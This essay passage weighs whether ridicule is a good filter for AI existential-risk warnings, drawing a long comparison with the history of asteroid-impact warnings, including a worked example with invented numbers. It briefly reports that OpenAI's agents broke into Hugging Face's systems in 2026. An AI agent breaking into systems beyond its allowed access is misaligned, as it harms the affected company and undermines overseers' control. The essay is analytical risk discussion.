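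Critics argue, without insulting anyone, that humanity will have several chances to step in before AI becomes an existential threat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that this is not a good enough reason to set the danger aside. Those chances help only if people can use them, and according to the July letter, the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole field.

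A change of status does not prove that the danger is real, and colleagues who influence one another do not judge independently. But the signatories know what the newest systems can do, and earlier critics had said that people warning about AI lacked this expertise.

### Warnings as marketing

When insiders warn about AI, critics can ask what they stand to gain. In an April 2023 Techdirt article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, argued that OpenAI's Sam Altman described AI as frightening because a product with enormous power attracts investors and employees. She also accused non-profits of making a living from panic. Grba adds that leading companies argue that only firms with strong internal controls should be allowed to build advanced AI, a rule that would protect those companies from competitors.

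Weiss-Blatt's article ends with a seven-item checklist for recognising an "AI doomer". Two items are about evidence and trade-offs, which are fair tests of an argument. Others are about whether the person has read too much science fiction or wants donations.

The letters give the charge some support. Until 2026 the heads of the three leading companies signed only the statement that asked for no restrictions, and not the letters that asked for them. The pause letter asked every company to stop together, which weakens the defence that no company can stop alone without falling behind. Even the July letter asked only for help in developing tools to control the pace. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague".

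Marketing is a less plausible motive for people who have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the companies, and the researchers in the surveys answered anonymously. By 2026, frightening capabilities could also cost a company money. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. OpenAI also paused some of its development work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

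Companies also have a financial reason to play down danger, as tobacco and oil companies did for decades. Yampolskiy uses this to explain why some people in the industry are sceptics. Critics can therefore cite a person's employer to discredit either a warning or a reassurance, whichever they dislike. Critics who dismiss outsiders for knowing too little and insiders for having too much at stake leave nobody who could give a credible warning, so they have to look at the argument itself.

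### From "hoax" to "regulatory capture"

Political dismissal continued after the September 2026 resignation and the companies' calls to slow down. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A hoax is a deliberate deception, and calling the fears one is no reason to think that people could control a superintelligent machine. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the surveys, because researchers had been giving similar estimates in private since 2016, when few voters or investors were paying attention.

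Trump later softened his language. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump had moved from denying the risk to acknowledging some of it and ranking it below competition with China. People can debate that ranking by asking how much a given rule would slow American companies and whether China might accept a similar one.

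David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to a law that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in November for the companies building the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called this "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to serve its own interests.

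Regulatory capture is a real danger, and Amodei has an obvious interest in how the law is written. But the charge concerns the remedy, and a law can favour large companies even when the danger it addresses is real, as safety rules for medicines sometimes do. Critics can test the charge against the plan's provisions. The waiting period would fall mainly on companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic, and could give rivals time to catch up. Costly tests could have the opposite effect if they also applied to small companies, so the overall effect depends largely on which companies the law would cover.

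## How well ridicule sorts false alarms from real dangers

Calling a warning a hoax or science fiction doesn't refute it, but ridicule could still be a useful filter. If scientists laugh at most false warnings and few correct ones, an official who ignores whatever they laugh at will save a lot of time and miss few real dangers.

### The case for quick dismissal

Most dramatic predictions fail. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that jolting trains drove passengers mad, and preachers have announced many dates for the end of the world. Anyone can write a prediction in an afternoon, while a specialist may need months to check it.

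Taking a false alarm seriously can also do harm. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) describes how a Chinese news agency mistranslated an American report in December 1989 and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China. The agency withdrew the story hours later, but the evening news had already led with it, and American newspapers reported panic in some places.

Astronomers have raised false alarms about asteroids. In March 1998 they announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028, and corrected this the next day. By 2000 NASA had reversed two such predictions in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. A reader who ignored every headline about an approaching asteroid would have been right each time, but should not have concluded that asteroids are harmless, because a mistake about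 one orbit is not evidence of how often large objects hit the Earth.

### The "giggle factor"

A few scientists saw the danger of asteroid impacts early. In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about what would happen if an asteroid a few miles wide struck the Earth, but hardly anyone followed this up. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported high levels of iridium in a layer of Italian rock from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is much more common in meteorites than in the Earth's crust. The team proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs, and around 1990 geologists recognised a huge crater in Mexico as the likely impact site.

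In July 1981 NASA brought astronomers, engineers and military experts to Snowmass, Colorado, to discuss the danger that another asteroid or comet impact would pose to civilisation. They drafted a 90-page report, which NASA never released. Some people suspected that the agency found it embarrassing, but Chapman, who had attended, later interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish the report.

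Other scientists were wary of the subject. In 1988 Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison submitted a paper on the present-day danger to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the past, but then relented and let them present a poster. *Science* later rejected their article without sending it to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

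Astronomers called the wider reaction the "giggle factor". Davis's *Risky business* (2021) quotes Lindley Johnson, who went on to run NASA's planetary defence programme: "We got laughed at a lot." When Vice President Dan Quayle told aerospace engineers in a speech that he was concerned about impacts, columnists mocked him. As late as 2001, Prospect's *Rocks in space* noted that some people put such worries down to "rocks in the head". The astronomer Jason Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan (2017) blame science fiction, "especially the campy variety", for a similar giggle factor that hinders the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

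Only 25% of Americans knew of the danger when Slovic polled them in the early 1990s, so most of the public was not ridiculing it.

### Telescopes and bombs

Congress took an interest in the asteroid threat before most people did. In 1990, after lobbying by aerospace engineers, a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. Morrison chaired the study on finding them, which NASA completed in 1992. His committee proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit.

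The study on stopping asteroids gave people a better reason for suspicion. It was held at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and its prominent members included the physicist Edward Teller, who championed the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Many participants wanted to use Star Wars technology against small asteroids, relying on a flawed analysis that overlooked how such objects burn up in the atmosphere. The organisers kept reporters out. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

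In *Colliding Worlds*, a critical history of this research, the science communication scholar Mellor (2007) holds the astronomers partly responsible. She argues that their stories of technology saving the world from asteroids required weapons to provide the ending, and that this helped make war in space seem legitimate. Chapman's account only partly supports this. He and Morrison told the meeting that small asteroids posed no significant danger, and Chapman refused to be named as an author of its report. But the astronomers kept meeting the weapons scientists, and Morrison later wrote a book chapter with Teller.

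Mellor's criticism concerns what people should do about asteroids more than whether asteroids are dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan accepted that they were dangerous but feared the technology for deflecting them, because a "madman" could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

In 1993, NASA sent Congress brief, watered-down reports, printed few copies and issued no press release. Chapman attributes this partly to the giggle factor and to Teller's plans. He also says the official in charge thought a search would compete with basic research. So ridicule was only one of several causes of the delay.

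### What changed officials' minds

In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Johnson, then an Air Force major, had published a paper on deflecting asteroids earlier that year and met with scepticism. In Smithsonian magazine's *Defenders of the Planet*, Johnson says the crash won over many people who had scoffed.

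Funding took longer, although Congress asked for a new search plan before the last piece of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 had hit Jupiter. Shoemaker's committee needed about a year to write the plan. By then public interest had faded, and NASA, citing its budget, advised against starting the search. The agency did not adopt the goal of finding 90% of the kilometre-wide asteroids within ten years until 1998. The same year saw the mistaken warning that an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, a critical hearing in Congress and two Hollywood films about impacts. The false alarm seems to have helped the astronomers' cause more than it hurt it.

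Astronomers could also estimate how many asteroids they were looking for. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) put the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre at about 1,100. Halfway through the ten years, astronomers had found nearly 60% of them and calculated that none of those would hit Earth within the next several centuries. Each discovery slightly reduced the remaining unknown risk, so officials could see what they were getting for the money.

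The asteroid search cost NASA only about $3 million a year. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro wrote that the hazard was well worth assessing, partly because doing so was "so cheap". Morrison writes that the search came to seem a "no brainer", though few people saw it that way when he proposed it.

The low price probably mattered more than the size of the danger. Two researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* judged the threat from impacts to be at least a thousand times smaller than that from climate change. Progress also slowed when the task became more expensive. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but didn't provide the money. Astronomers have since found 11,209, about 45% of the estimated total, according to The American Scholar's *Asteroid Hunters*.

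### From Chelyabinsk to 2024 YR4

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide, which nobody had seen coming, exploded over the Chelyabinsk region of Russia and injured some 1,600 people. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* describes how a small deflection research effort at Los Alamos expanded afterwards. Yet that same year NASA's head, Charles Bolden, told Congress that impacts were "not an issue that we should worry about in the near term" (Marks, 2015, *Heaven Can’t Wait*). That was compatible with the danger being real, since a large impact in any given decade is very unlikely. Even so, by 2021 NASA's planetary defence budget was almost 40 times what it had been 15 years earlier, though still under 1% of the agency's total, Davis reports.

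People still dismissed the idea of deflecting an asteroid after they had accepted that asteroids were dangerous. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial of 2000 called the search for asteroids urgent but deflecting one "the stuff of fantasy". In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. The crash shortened the moon's orbit by more than half an hour, although the planners had expected only about ten minutes. A small, early push can be enough to save the Earth, because the change in the asteroid's position grows over the years, as Torbet explains in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (2026).

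The warning system had its first real test soon afterwards, with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024. On 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reports that the chance reached 3.1% in mid-February and fell sharply a week later.

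A careful search often produces that rise and fall, even though it can look like a blunder. In a simplified case, astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line that is 100 Earth diameters long and includes the Earth. The chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the line shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

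Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates that the asteroid is about 60 metres wide and reports that observations from February 2026 rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century. If it had been on a collision course, governments would have had to improvise much of their response. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, argue that the episode showed the need for ready-to-use international agreements.

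### Alarms that faded or were averted

Other warnings had less clear outcomes. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and the American government issued strict rules in 1976. No epidemic followed, even after officials relaxed the rules for most experiments, which suggests that the early fears were exaggerated.

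The year 2000 bug was a real fault. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years fixing the problem, at a cost of billions, and 1 January 2000 brought only minor failures. Many people decided that the experts had panicked, although programmers could demonstrate the fault beforehand by setting a computer's clock forward. How much of the spending was necessary is less clear. Some countries that did far less, such as Italy, also had few problems, but they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

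In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered with evidence that particles from space have hit planets and stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying them. The survival of the stars is important to the argument because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

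An averted danger and a false alarm look alike afterwards because in both cases nothing happens. To tell them apart, people have to work out what would have happened without the precautions. They can test the mechanism, as the programmers did with their clocks, or compare places that took precautions with places that did not. If a spacecraft deflects an asteroid headed for Earth, astronomers will be able to calculate where it would have hit, but few other dangers allow such a clear answer. Some cases fit neither category. Nobody deflected the asteroid 2024 YR4, but the warning about it wasn't a mistake, because 3.1% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of impact on the evidence available that week.

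### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people issue 200 warnings and 10 of them are about real dangers. Ridicule leads the public to dismiss 171 of the 190 false alarms, but also 6 of the 10 warnings about real dangers.

| | Real | False | Total | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| Taken seriously | 4 | 19 | 23 | 17% |
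| Rejected | 6 | 171 | 177 | 3.4% |

Ridicule is informative here. The share of real dangers is more than three times as high among the warnings people take seriously as among all warnings, so an official with time to examine only 23 should start with the ones taken seriously. But most of the real dangers are among the rejected warnings, and a rejected warning is still about two-thirds as likely to be real as one picked at random from all the warnings.

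Ridicule sorts 175 of the 200 cases correctly (87.5%), but high accuracy is easy to achieve when real dangers are rare. Someone who ridiculed every warning would be right 95% of the time and would miss all ten dangers.

Six of the 177 rejected warnings were about real dangers. If examining a real warning always averts the harm, examining all 177 is worth the money when the harm from one real danger is more than about 30 times (177/6) the cost of one examination. If an examination costs $1 million, the harm has to exceed about $30 million, which is small for a catastrophe. If examining a real warning averts the harm only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about $300 million.

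This reasoning can justify too much, because anyone can invent a story about the end of the world and claim that the harm would be so vast that even a tiny chance deserves an inquiry. If only one such story in a billion were true, weighing the chance against the harm could give a very different answer. Officials can guard against this problem by starting with an inexpensive review and spending more only if the danger still seems plausible. Work on asteroids followed roughly this process, from a workshop to a committee, then to a few million dollars a year for telescopes, and much later to a spacecraft costing about $250 million.

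### Why history cannot supply the real numbers

Famous cases can't provide true numbers to replace the invented ones. People who defend unpopular warnings remember the meteorites and the asteroids, while sceptics remember the failed prophecies. People retell the story of a ridiculed warning that later proved right and soon forget one that came to nothing, so the famous cases make ridicule look less reliable than it is.

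Other gaps in the record make ridicule look more accurate. People count averted dangers as false alarms, and scientists who expect to be laughed at may never publish their warnings. The record also can't include the worst possible mistake, ridiculing a warning of human extinction that comes true, because no one would be left to record it.

A fairer test would begin with a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every prediction of mass death in certain journals and newspapers between 1950 and 1980. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes would rate how scornfully people had responded to each warning, and a separate group would judge whether the danger had been real.

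That second judgment would be difficult even for asteroids, because no large one has hit the Earth since 1980 and astronomers know of none on its way. The warning still counts as real because astronomers were making a claim about how often impacts happen, which the evidence supports. Chapman estimates that an object wider than a kilometre hits about once every 100,000 years. At that rate, the chance of such an impact in the 17 years between the Snowmass workshop and NASA's adoption of its goal was about 1 in 6,000. The delay did no damage, but nobody could have known that at the time.

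### What AI shares with asteroids

People have laughed at warnings about AI catastrophe much as they laughed at warnings about asteroids, and for some of the same reasons. Films had made both dangers familiar as entertainment before most officials considered them. Some of the people giving each warning also stood to gain. Astronomers wanted telescopes, weapons laboratories wanted work after the Cold War, and AI companies may want rules that suit them. The asteroid case shows that a danger can be real even when people who warn about it stand to gain.

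But AI lacks most of what made the asteroid risk easy to accept. Nobody can list the AI systems that might become dangerous and cross them off, because companies keep building new ones. There is no equivalent of craters from which to estimate how often AI disasters happen. No test can rule out danger from an AI system for a century, as astronomers can for a particular asteroid. No industry loses money when NASA looks for asteroids. AI testing and safety research are also fairly cheap, but slowing AI development could cost companies and countries a great deal.

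Visible events may also be less persuasive for AI than for asteroids. The Chelyabinsk meteor was alarming because the same physics governs small and large impacts. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, people could reasonably disagree about whether this was a small version of losing control of AI or just a security failure. But AI researchers can run experiments on existing systems, while asteroid researchers had to wait for a comet to hit Jupiter.

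The most important difference may be the risk of delay. Asteroids are no more likely to hit the Earth this year than they were in 1981, so officials could hesitate for 17 years at little risk. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, the same hesitation could be far riskier.
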